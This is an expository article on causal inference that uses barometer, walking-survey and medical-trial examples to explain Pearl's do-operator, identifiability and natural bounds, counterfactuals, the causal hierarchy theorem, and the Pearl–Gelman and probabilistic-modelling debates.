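# Causal models and statistical models: what causal structure adds, and why it matters for AI systems that act

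## Distributions, causal graphs and interventions

When a barometer's needle drops, showing that air pressure has fallen, a storm is often on the way. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. Low pressure causes both the drop and the storm, so they tend to occur together even though neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) traces this example to a 1969 work by Jeffrey.

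A *statistical model* describes how variables such as the reading and the storm occur together under the observed conditions. A *causal model* also describes how they would behave if someone changed part of the system. A forecaster needs only the statistical model, because forecasting doesn't change the weather. Someone who wants to change an outcome needs a causal model, and so does software that acts on its own predictions. The distinction developed in genetics, economics and epidemiology, and it now matters for AI systems too because most machine learning produces statistical models.

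### What a statistical model contains

Take three variables with two values each: the pressure Z (low or high), the reading X (low or high) and the weather Y (storm or no storm). Suppose that 1,000 days of records, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, look like this:

| Pressure | Reading | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 180 | 126 |
| low | high | 20 | 14 |
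| high | low | 80 | 4 |
| high | high | 720 | 36 |

The *joint distribution* of the three variables assigns a probability to each of the eight combinations of their values. For instance, low pressure, a low reading and a storm occur together with probability 0.126, and low pressure and a low reading occur without a storm with probability 0.054. Nobody interfered with the barometer or the weather on these days, so this is the *observational distribution*.

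A *conditional distribution* describes one variable among the cases where another has a particular value. P(Y = y | X = x) is the joint probability of x and y divided by the probability of x. The needle stood low on 260 days, and 130 of those had storms, so P(storm | reading low) = 0.50. It stood high on the other 740 days, and 50 of those had storms, so P(storm | reading high) is about 0.07. Over all days, the probability of a storm is 0.18. Conditioning narrows our focus to some of the cases, which changes our view of the world but not the world itself (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016, *The Effects of Interventions*).

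Supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, mostly involves estimating conditional distributions. The learner uses examples that pair an input X with a label Y to approximate P(Y | X), such as the probability that an image contains a dog or that a patient with certain blood pressure readings will have heart failure. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that this requires every example to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the cases the learner is later used on to come from that same distribution. Under those conditions, and with enough data, statistical theory guarantees that suitable algorithms approach the lowest achievable error. A learner trained on the barometer records would arrive at 0.50 and 0.07. Those are the right numbers for forecasting, and a learner that ignored the needle because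 it causes nothing would forecast worse.

### Graphs, mechanisms and equations

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, with no way of following the arrows round in a circle. The variables with arrows into X are the *parents* of X. For the weather the graph is

X ← Z → Y

with pressure as the only parent of both the reading and the storm. "Directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram. If we added the rising of moist air as a step between pressure and storm, pressure would become an indirect cause.

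Much of the content of such a graph is in its missing arrows. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that an arrow only allows for an effect, which the data may show to be large or small, while a missing arrow rules the effect out. The key assumption in the barometer case is that there is no arrow from X to Y. This assumption comes from knowing how barometers work, since the table alone would fit other graphs equally well.

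A *mechanism* is the rule by which one variable responds to its parents. Mechanisms usually involve chance, so they can be written as conditional probabilities. In the records, pressure is low on 20% of days. The instrument shows the true pressure 90% of the time, whether the pressure is high or low. Storms come on 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of high-pressure days.

A *structural causal model* goes into more detail. It gives each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything else that bears on that variable. With U_Z, U_X and U_Y as random numbers between 0 and 1, each drawn independently of the others, a structural causal model of the barometer could be:

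- Z is low if U_Z is below 0.2, and otherwise high.
- X matches Z if U_X is below 0.9, and otherwise shows the opposite.
- Y is a storm if U_Y is below 0.7 on a low-pressure day, or below 0.05 on a high-pressure day.

If we repeatedly draw values for the three noise terms and calculate the pressure, then the reading and the weather, the frequencies approach those in the table. The model assumes that the noise terms are independent, which is a causal assumption. If the instrument's errors and the chance of a storm shared a source, such as humidity that both jams the needle and helps clouds form, the graph would be missing a common cause.

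These equations resemble the ones in a statistics course, but in a structural causal model the variable on the left takes its value from the terms on the right. Pearl illustrates this with a disease x that produces a symptom y by the rule y = βx + u. Algebra allows us to rewrite the rule as x = (y − u)/β, but read causally, this equation would wrongly mean that the symptom produces the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright addressed this problem in the 1920s by drawing arrows beside his equations to show the direction of causation.

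When the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

For the barometer example, the factorization is P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z). The probability of low pressure, a low reading and a storm is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.126, as in the table. All eight probabilities follow from five numbers, one for the pressure, two for the reading and two for the storm.

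Pressure is a *confounder* here, a common cause that makes two variables correlated even if neither affects the other. When one variable does affect the other, a confounder distorts the apparent size of the effect. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2026) gives the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work without the training. Comparing people who took the course with people who didn't therefore mixes the effect of the course with the effect of motivation.

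### What an intervention changes

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In a structural causal model, the intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes all the arrows into X and keeps those out of it. For example, holding a barometer's needle down with a finger cuts the arrow from pressure to reading. The needle then carries no information about the pressure, but the pressure still produces storms at its usual rate.

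The distribution of the variables after an intervention is an *interventional distribution*, written P(Y | do(X = x)) where Y is the variable of interest. To calculate it, start from the product above and strike out the factor for the variable somebody has set:

P(v | do(x)) = product of P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) over all variables vᵢ not set

with the value x filled in wherever X occurs as a parent. This is the *truncated factorisation*. Wang and colleagues credit it to Robins, who published it in 1986 as the g-formula. Others found it again independently, so it also goes by the names "manipulation theorem" and "truncation formula".

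Now hold the needle at low. The factor P(x | z) drops out, leaving P(z, y | do(X = low)) = P(z) P(y | z). To get the chance of a storm, add up the low-pressure and high-pressure days:

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18

Holding the needle at high gives the same sum, because x no longer appears in it. Observing a low needle raises the probability of a storm from 0.18 to 0.50, but setting the needle to low leaves it at 0.18.

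Pearl, Glymour and Jewell write the same calculation in a way that shows where observing and intervening differ. Both start from the joint probabilities of a low reading and a storm, which are 0.126 with low pressure and 0.004 with high pressure. Conditioning divides both by the overall probability of a low reading, which gives (0.126 + 0.004)/0.26 = 0.50. Intervening divides each by the probability of a low reading *at that pressure*, which gives 0.126/0.9 + 0.004/0.1 = 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. Low readings on high-pressure days are rare in the records because the instrument seldom errs, and dividing by 0.1 gives those days the weight they would have if someone set the reading by hand.

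For some variables, the two operations give the same result. Pressure has no parents in this graph, so there is no arrow to cut. If someone could force the pressure low, storms would follow on 70% of days, as on the low-pressure days in the records. For the storm, the operations again give different results. Only 60 of the 820 stormless days, about 7%, had low pressure, but a machine that dispersed every storm would leave pressure low on 20% of days, as before.

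Schölkopf and colleagues say that a statistical model specifies one distribution, while a causal model specifies a set of them, one for each possible intervention. In the barometer example, an experimenter can leave each of the three variables alone or fix it at either of its two values, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 situations, including the one with no intervention. The graph and the same five numbers are enough to calculate the distribution for each situation.

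An intervention can also change a factor without removing it. For example, replacing the barometer with one that errs three times in ten changes P(x | z). Schölkopf and colleagues call this a soft intervention. The calculation is the same as for setting the needle by hand, except that a new factor replaces the old one.

All of this assumes that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, a property the literature calls autonomy or modularity. This is easier to accept for an instrument's needle than for people. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who behaves differently because of being treated, or whose treatment changes how doctors record the outcome. The rule linking treatment to outcome is then different from the one that held before the intervention, so applying the truncated factorisation to the old rule gives a wrong answer. The remedy, if there is one, is to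 include the side effect in the model.

### Why randomising a variable works

Suppose an experimenter who doesn't know the graph wants to test whether the needle causes storms. Each morning the experimenter tosses a coin and fixes the needle at low for heads and high for tails. Over 1,000 days, about 500 will be "low" days. Because the coin toss is independent of the weather, about 100 of those days will have low pressure, with 70 storms, and about 400 will have high pressure, with 20 storms. The storm rate on "low" days is therefore about 90 in 500, or 0.18, and the rate on "high" days is the same.

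The coin replaces the factor P(x | z) with one half, whatever the value of z. The graph for the experimental data therefore has no arrow from Z into X, so conditioning on X in those data gives the same distribution as intervening on X. The frequency of storms on "low" days estimates P(storm | do(X = low)). The experimenter doesn't need to list or measure the confounders, because the coin cuts every arrow into X, including arrows from causes nobody has thought of. If X and Y are still associated by more than chance would explain, X must affect Y.

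What counts is how X gets its value, and having a human hand on the needle is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who looks at the atmospheric pressure first and then freely chooses a needle position to match. The needle goes on predicting storms, though it still causes none. The same entry sets out four conditions on a proper intervention on X for the purpose of testing its effect on Y:

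- The intervention alone decides the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself come from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

Reading the pressure first violates the third condition. A drug trial in which patients recover because they know they are receiving treatment violates the second. Assigning treatment by coin toss does not prevent this, so trials give the comparison group a placebo. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell also mention participants who drop out, skip their medication or misreport what they took, and in each case the coin toss no longer fully determines who gets the drug. We cannot randomise the causes of wildfires and much else, so we have to compute the interventional distribution from observational data and causal assumptions, using adjustment formulas derived from the truncated factorisation.

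### Three kinds of question

Pearl's note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts questions by the information needed to answer them. The first layer covers associations, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Sales records, which are a sample from the observational distribution, are enough to answer this. The second layer covers the effects of actions, such as what doubling the price of toothpaste would do to sales. Past records may include days with high prices, but the shopkeeper had reasons for charging more on those days, and customers may react differently to a new pricing policy. The answer depends on an interventional distribution. The third layer covers *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, if my headache went away after I took an aspirin, would it have gone away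 without one?

Questions about acting and questions about what would have happened both involve imagining a change, but they can have different answers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Peters and co-authors. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly; you call heads and lose. A policy of calling heads has the same expected payoff as one of calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, you would have won the $10,000 by calling tails.

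A counterfactual question uses what has already happened in a case as evidence about that case's noise terms. For example, we might ask whether a storm that came on a low-pressure day would still have come had the pressure been high. In the structural causal model above, the storm means that U_Y was below 0.7, and a storm at high pressure requires U_Y to be below 0.05, so the probability is 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07. If we change the model so that high-pressure storms come when U_Y is above 0.95 instead of below 0.05, they remain just as frequent and all 27 distributions stay the same, but the counterfactual probability drops to zero. Even a perfect set of experiments on pressure, needles and storms could not tell the two models apart. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore treat the causal graph with its probabilities as sufficient for interventional questions, but not for counterfactual ones,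 which need a model that specifies the equations and the noise.

Researchers in medicine and economics mostly use another notation for these questions. They write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome the same person would have without it, and call the pair *potential outcomes*. Jerzy Neyman introduced them for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. Nobody sees both outcomes for one person, since each person either takes the aspirin or does not, so most studies estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over a population. For interventional questions, the two notations are equivalent. Pearl notes that P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that the potential outcome under x equals y. With a low needle as the treatment and a storm as the outcome, the average effect is 0.18 − 0.18 = 0.

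## Why the same data can fit causal models that disagree

Calculating a joint distribution from a causal model is routine, as the barometer example showed. Inferring the model from the distribution is harder, because many models can produce the same distribution. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. They may be correlated because smoking causes cancer, or because people with a genetic disposition to smoke also carry a gene that raises their risk of cancer. If genes were the whole explanation, giving up smoking would not prevent cancer, but the observed data could be the same as if smoking caused it.

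The general argument has two premises:

1. Observations of an undisturbed system, however many, reveal at most its observational distribution.
2. For any observational distribution of two or more variables, there are causal models that produce it but have different interventional distributions.

When causal models fit the same observations but disagree about the effect of an intervention, those observations alone cannot determine what the intervention would do. Anyone who infers an effect from them must have ruled out some of the models on other grounds.

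Premise 1 is close to a definition. It does not apply to records that span a change in the system, such as a new barometer halfway through the year, because those records come from more than one distribution. Premise 2 needs a proof, and two variables are enough to show how the proof works.

### Three models of one survey

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they take a daily walk (X) and whether they sleep well (Y), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of them walk, half sleep well, and the two answers match for 80% of people:

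| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 400 | 100 |
| Don't walk | 100 | 400 |

To leave sampling error aside, assume that these proportions hold exactly in the whole population. Three different structural causal models produce them:

- **Exercise model.** A fair coin decides whether a person walks. Walking affects sleep, so that Y equals X with probability 0.8.
- **Energy model.** A fair coin decides whether a person sleeps well. Rested people feel up to a walk, so that X equals Y with probability 0.8.
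- **Schedule model.** A fair coin decides whether a person works regular hours, which the survey didn't ask about. People with regular hours walk and the others don't. Of those with regular hours, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the others. Walking and sleep have no effect on each other.

Suppose a health service gets everyone to walk, which is the intervention do(X = 1). In the exercise model, sleep still depends on walking, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8. In the energy model, the intervention replaces the equation for walking but doesn't change the coin flip that determines sleep, so the probability stays at 0.5. In the schedule model, people keep their working hours, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

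A trial that assigned walks by coin toss could therefore show whether the exercise model is right, but it could not distinguish the energy model from the schedule model. Distinguishing those two would require intervening on sleep, perhaps with a treatment that gives everyone a good night's sleep. People would then walk more if the energy model is right, but not if the schedule model is right.

| Model | Walkers who sleep well | Sleep well if everyone must walk | Walk if everyone sleeps well |
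|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Energy | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Schedule | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A machine learning system trained to predict sleep from walking would output 0.8 for walkers whichever model is true, so its accuracy provides no evidence about the other two columns.

A quantity is *identifiable* if we can compute it from the available data, given certain causal assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl prove that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two models that satisfy the assumptions and match on the data but differ on the quantity. The exercise and energy models are such a pair for the effect of walking, when the survey is the only data and we assume nothing about what causes what.

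### How far the data narrow the answer

Other models of the survey give values besides 0.8 and 0.5. To find the limits, consider walkers and non-walkers separately. A rule that everyone must walk changes nothing for the 500 people who walk already, so 400 of them go on sleeping well. Nobody has observed the other 500 after a walk. If q is the share of them who would sleep well after one, then

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.4 + 0.5q

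The exercise model has q = 0.8, and the other two have q = 0.2. But q could be 0 if people avoid walking because of bad knees that would keep them awake afterwards, or 1 if the people who never walk are the ones a walk would help. We can build a model that fits the survey for any q between 0 and 1 by including a hidden variable that determines both who walks and how each person responds. The data are therefore consistent with any value from 0.4 to 0.9.

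The same reasoning gives limits for any X and Y:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

The width of this range is 1 − P(x), the share of cases in which X had some other value. Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, calls these limits the *natural bounds* and credits them to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive them by linear programming, which also shows that they are sharp, meaning that no narrower range is guaranteed to hold without further assumptions. The derivation needs one assumption, which they call consistency and which here means that a person who would have walked anyway sleeps just as well when walking is compulsory.

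A larger survey would estimate the four proportions in the table more precisely but would give no information about q. With 1,000 respondents, the lower limit of 0.4 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With a million, the margin is about a tenth of a point, but the range still runs from 0.4 to 0.9.

Knowing the order of events doesn't settle which model is right either. If the walk always comes before the night in question, we can discard the energy model, but a hidden common cause and every value of q remain possible. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) includes an example with four possible treatments, where we know treatment comes before outcome. About 14% of cases received the treatment of interest, and the data allow its success rate to be anything from 0.023 to 0.882.

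The survey can't even show whether walking is good or bad for sleep. By the same calculation, if nobody walked, the proportion sleeping well would be between 0.1 and 0.6. The effect of walking is the proportion if everyone walked minus the proportion if nobody did, so it could be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* gives Manski's general result that, for an outcome between 0 and 1, this range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, the data still halve the range that was possible beforehand. Here, the survey rules out the possibility that compulsory walking would lower the proportion of good sleepers by more than 20 percentage points.

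### Larger systems

With three or more variables, observations can exclude some causal graphs. In the barometer graph X ← Z → Y, the reading X and the storm Y are independent once we know the pressure Z. The chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y also imply this independence and no other. Causal graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and no test of independence can distinguish them.

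The graph X → Z ← Y belongs to a different class. Let X and Y be two coin tosses and Z a lamp that lights when they match. The tosses are independent, but once we know that the lamp is on, we can infer either toss from the other. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the barometer data, so with enough data we could tell which class the graph belongs to.

Models in the same class can still differ in the effects of interventions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, compare the two chains. Suppose the variable at the start of each chain is a fair coin, and each later variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. Both chains then produce the same joint distribution. In X → Z → Y, if X is set to 1, Y equals 1 when both copies are correct or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. In X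 ← Z ← Y, setting X does not affect Y, so the probability that Y equals 1 stays at 0.5.

Two associated variables have no independences to test, so the exercise, energy and schedule models belong to the same class. Bellot shows that the limits for that class are exactly the natural bounds. With more variables, the independences in the data can give narrower limits, provided those independences reflect missing arrows and aren't coincidences.

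The number of graphs in a class can grow quickly with the number of variables. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers systems in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. With ten variables, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible causal orders. For a typical distribution, each order has a model that fits the data perfectly and implies its own set of intervention effects.

As in the barometer example, a causal model supplements the joint distribution with another distribution for every possible intervention. Each two-valued variable can be left alone or set to either value, so two variables give 3 × 3 = 9 distributions, of which the survey estimates one. Ten such variables give 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

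Emadi measures what causal structure adds as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that could produce the interventional distributions from the observational one. In one example with 21 variables, a fair coin sets the first variable and the next ten copy it. Each of the last ten is 1 if the first variable and all the copies with arrows into it are 1, and 0 otherwise. Without intervention, all 21 variables always have the same value, no matter which of the 100 possible arrows between the two groups of ten exist. The observational distribution is trivial to describe, but specifying which arrows exist would take about 100 more bits. No amount of passive data would reveal any of the arrows, but an experimenter could find them all in ten experiments by fixing each copy at 0 in turn and seeing which of the last ten variables are then always 0.

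Emadi designed this system to make the gap as large as possible. Most real data contain some independences, which give some information about the graph.

### When experiments run out too

Even a complete set of experiments leaves some questions open, as the two versions of the storm equation showed. The disagreement can be total. Imagine a trial in which a coin toss decides whether each patient gets a treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and Y = 1 means that the patient survives. Let U be a hidden trait that half of the patients have, and compare two models:

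- **No-effect model.** Y = U, so patients with the trait survive and the others die.
- **Reversal model.** Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

In both models, half of the treated patients survive and so do half of the untreated ones. Forcing any combination of X and Y gives matching results as well. But the two models disagree about every individual:

| Patient | No-effect model | Reversal model |
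|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | dies with or without treatment | survives only with treatment |
| U = 1 | survives with or without treatment | survives only without treatment |

Now consider a patient who got the treatment and died. Would this patient have survived without it? *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* names the three steps of answering a counterfactual question:

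1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to work out the noise terms. In the no-effect model, Y = 0 means that U = 0. In the reversal model, 1 xor U = 0, so U = 1.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X with X = 0, and keep the value of U from the first step.
3. **Prediction.** Calculate Y. The no-effect model gives Y = 0, so the patient would have died anyway. The reversal model gives 0 xor 1 = 1, so the patient would have survived.

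We answer a question about an intervention by averaging over all values of U, without abduction, and both models give one half. To find out by experiment which model is right, we would need a second run with the same patient in the same state. That is possible only in a simulation, which a programmer can rerun with the same random numbers.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which nearly all resistant patients have and nobody else does. As a result, 74% of treated patients in the records survive, compared with only 32% of untreated ones. Yet if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if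 nobody did.

For an untreated patient who died, abduction lowers the probability of resistance from 25% to about 2%, because most resistant patients get the drug and most of those who don't get it survive. Since the drug saves only resistant patients, the probability that it would have saved this one is also about 2%. By the same steps, about 60% of the patients who received the drug would have survived without it, compared with the 74% who survived with it. The doctors were therefore right to give it to those patients, even though giving it to everyone would do great harm.

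Experiments put limits on counterfactuals even without a full model. Tian and Pearl consider the share of people who would survive with a treatment and die without it. This share is at least the survival rate with treatment minus the survival rate without it. It is at most the survival rate with treatment or the death rate without it, whichever is smaller. In the coin-toss trial, these limits are 0 and 0.5. The share is 0 in the no-effect model and 0.5 in the reversal model. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula gives the tightest possible limits for treatments and outcomes with any number of values.

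Such limits matter in court, where a claimant may have to show that an exposure more likely than not caused a disease. If the exposure multiplies the risk by R and there is no confounding, the probability that an exposed patient would have stayed healthy without the exposure is at least 1 − 1/R. Courts have often required R to be above 2, which guarantees a probability above one half. Tian and Pearl call this practice conservative because the true probability can be above one half even when R is lower.

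### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. Pearl's three layers of questions concern associations, interventions and counterfactuals. A layer *collapses* to a lower one if any model that matches the true model on the lower layer must also match it on the higher one. Their result, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, is that the layers remain distinct for almost all structural causal models.

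Associations never determine the effects of every intervention. Whatever the true model is, the proof constructs a rival that fits the same associations but predicts a different effect for some intervention. If the variables depend on each other, the rival can have a single hidden variable that determines all of them, much as working hours do in the schedule model. If no variable affects any other, the rival has an effect that never shows up in data collected without intervening. For example, suppose the recovery rate is 50% both among patients who take a treatment and among those who don't. The treatment may be useless, as these rates would normally suggest. It could also be that a quarter of all patients would recover only with the treatment, and none of them ever takes it. Giving it to everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

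Experiments are sometimes enough to determine counterfactuals. If a lamp always lights when its switch is on and never when it is off, we can learn from experiments with the switch what would have happened on any past occasion. When outcomes involve chance, there is usually a rival model that fits the same experiments but implies different counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, show this with a treatment that affects nobody, where half of patients survive regardless and half die regardless. In the rival model, 1% of all patients, taken from the first half, survive only if treated, and another 1%, taken from the second half, survive only if untreated. The survival rate is still 50% with or without treatment, but the treatment now saves 1% of patients and kills another 1%. Raising both figures from 1% to 50% gives the reversal model.

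"Almost all" here means all except a set with zero volume. For a fixed list of variables, each with finitely many values, a model's answers to all questions in the three layers form a finite list of probabilities, which is a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any layer collapses have no volume in this space, just as a line drawn on a square has no area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of a collapse.

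But the mechanisms that people study were not drawn at random. Models in which one variable has no effect on another, such as the barometer model, also have no volume, because they need some probabilities to be exactly zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show how common collapse is among real systems. Ibeling and Icard similarly note that different sets of models can all be "small" in some sense, and that a causal assumption that ignores one of them still needs a justification.

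Their own version of the theorem concerns what evidence could establish, and doesn't depend on volume. Suppose someone flips the switch a million times and the lamp never fails. The connection may be perfect, or it may fail once in a billion flips. If there is any chance of failure in both directions, experiments no longer determine the counterfactuals exactly. So the lamp may be an exception to the theorem, but nobody could confirm that by flipping the switch.

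Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. They show that a verifiable hypothesis must be an open set, meaning that if it holds for some collection of interventional distributions, it also holds for all sufficiently similar ones. The collections that fix every counterfactual form a *meager* set, which contains no nonempty open set. It is therefore impossible to verify that the interventional distributions fix every counterfactual, even for someone who sees the results of every possible experiment and knows the order in which the variables take their values. So no assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual conclusions in general can be verified by experiment.

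### Particular cases

The theorem concerns exact answers, but an approximate answer can be good enough. If 99% of people already took a daily walk, the natural bounds on the effect of making everyone walk would be only one percentage point apart. Or suppose a lamp fails to light 1% of the time when its switch is on, and lights 1% of the time when the switch is off. The probability that the lamp would respond correctly to both switch positions on a given occasion is then between 0.98 and 0.99, by Tian and Pearl's limits.

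Collapse also requires that *every* question in the higher layer be answerable from the lower one. Even when the layers are distinct, many individual questions can be answered exactly from the lower layer. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine patients who choose between an AI physician and a human one. Of the three quarters who choose the AI, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the human. In a randomised trial, however, survival is 88.75% with the AI and 93.75% with the human.

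We can use the two sets of figures together to answer the counterfactual question of how the patients who chose the human would have done with the AI. The AI's survival rate in the trial is an average over patients who would have chosen it and patients who wouldn't. If r is the rate for patients who would have chosen the human, then 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × r = 0.8875, so r = 0.85. These patients would have done better with the AI. The same calculation shows that 98% of the patients who chose the AI would have survived with the human. The best policy for this population is to give all patients the physician they didn't choose, which brings survival to 95%.

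The theorem is about inference without causal assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is not a general impossibility result, and that many of the field's best-known results show which assumptions are enough to infer effects from observations. In the survey, it would be enough to know that the walk comes before the night's sleep and that the two have no common cause. That would rule out the energy and schedule models. Then q would have to be 0.8, and the probability of sleeping well if everyone walked would be exactly 0.8. The survey can't show whether there is a common cause, because the schedule model fits it just as well.

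## Whether causal information lies outside probability theory

Hardly anyone disputes that the walking survey gives a definite answer only with causal assumptions. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary probability theory can express such assumptions or whether they require extra mathematics, such as the do-operator.

### Pearl and Gelman

In January 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman published *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (Gelman, 2019), a review of the popular book by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. He praised the book's examples but was baffled that Pearl kept taking statistical problems and "wrapping them in a causal structure". He admitted that Pearl was just as baffled by statisticians who discuss causal problems in the language of statistical models. He also asked Pearl to recognise that standard tools, including hierarchical regression and poststratification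 (reweighting a sample to match a population), solve real causal problems.

In an exchange reprinted in *More on Gelman's views of causal inference* (Pearl, 2019), Pearl refused, writing that no one can answer a causal question without "snapping out of statistical vocabulary", because the tools on Gelman's list cannot represent causal assumptions. Poststratification, for example, requires choosing which variables to stratify by, and the right choice depends on what causes what.

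Gelman replied that they agreed. However well we fit the regression y = a + bx + cz + error, we can't read b and c as causal effects without further assumptions. He had used "the apparatus of statistics" to mean the tools together with those assumptions, which statisticians often state in terms of potential outcomes. He thought the remaining disagreement was about terminology.

Some of the disagreement between Pearl and Gelman was about the word "statistical". Pearl uses it for whatever can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables. Potential outcomes can't be defined from that distribution alone, so he counts them as an addition to statistics, while Gelman counts them as part of it.

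But Pearl also thought that stating assumptions was not enough, because an analyst has to work out what they imply before using the data. He offered a toy problem in which education affects skill, and skill alone determines salary. The graph education → skill → salary makes it easy to see how to find the effect of education on salary. Education has no parents in the graph, so comparing the salaries of people with different amounts of education gives the effect. An analyst who adjusts for every available variable would compare people with equal skill and wrongly conclude that education has no effect on salary. Pearl asked Gelman's readers to solve the problem without a graph, and reported that nobody tried.

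### One probability model for two worlds

In *Position*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) respond to Pearl's call for concrete examples. They argue that probability theory is enough to answer any causal question, provided we write down a joint distribution over every setting we care about, including settings nobody has observed.

Their main example is a survey of people with headaches. Each person reports the initial severity Z, the dose of aspirin T and the duration Y. People chose their own doses, and the model is

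T = Zᵃ × ε_T

Y = (Zᵇ / Tᶜ) × ε_Y

where ε_T and ε_Y are independent noise terms, and the logarithms of Z and of both noise terms follow bell curves. Worse headaches lead people to take more aspirin (a > 0) and also last longer (b > 0). The number c measures how well aspirin works. In their simulation a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1, so doubling the dose halves the headache.

The survey data suggest the opposite. If we plot the logarithm of duration against the logarithm of dose, the slope is

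abσ_Z² / (a²σ_Z² + σ_T²) − c

where σ_Z and σ_T are the standard deviations of log Z and log ε_T. (The formula printed in the paper is different, but this one follows from the paper's equations.) The first term comes from severity and the second from aspirin. With the simulation's values of 0.15 and 0.07, the slope is 1.63 − 1 = 0.63, which means that people who took 10% more aspirin had headaches about 6% longer. If aspirin did nothing (c = 0), their headaches would be about 17% longer.

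To find the effect of assigning a dose t*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second set of variables, Z*, T* and Y*, for a world in which someone else decides how much aspirin people take. They then state how the two worlds are related:

- Severity has the same distribution in both.
- The assigned dose is t*, whatever the severity.
- Duration depends on severity and dose by the same rule in both.

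The joint distribution of everything is then

p(z*) q(t*) p(y* | z*, t*) × [product over respondents of p(zᵢ) p(tᵢ | zᵢ) p(yᵢ | zᵢ, tᵢ)] × p(θ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, including b and c, and q(t*) puts all the probability on the assigned dose. Because both worlds share θ, we can use the survey to learn about the unobserved world. The rest is ordinary Bayesian inference. We update the distribution of θ with the survey data, then we calculate the average of Y*. For given parameters, that average is proportional to 1/(t*)ᶜ. Assigning 10% more aspirin makes headaches about 9% shorter if c = 1 and has no effect if c = 0.

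The calculation never uses do(T = t*), although the three factors for the second world are the truncated factorisation in different notation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept this and don't suggest abandoning the do-operator, which they regard as a convenient shorthand for specifying the second world.

Their answer depends on which parts the two worlds share. A modeller could instead assume that the distribution of severity *at each dose*, p(z | t), carries over to the second world, which would make sense if the dose somehow determined the severity. The same data and rules of probability would then imply that assigning 10% more aspirin makes headaches 6% longer. The survey can't show which assumption is right, because all the respondents chose their own dose.

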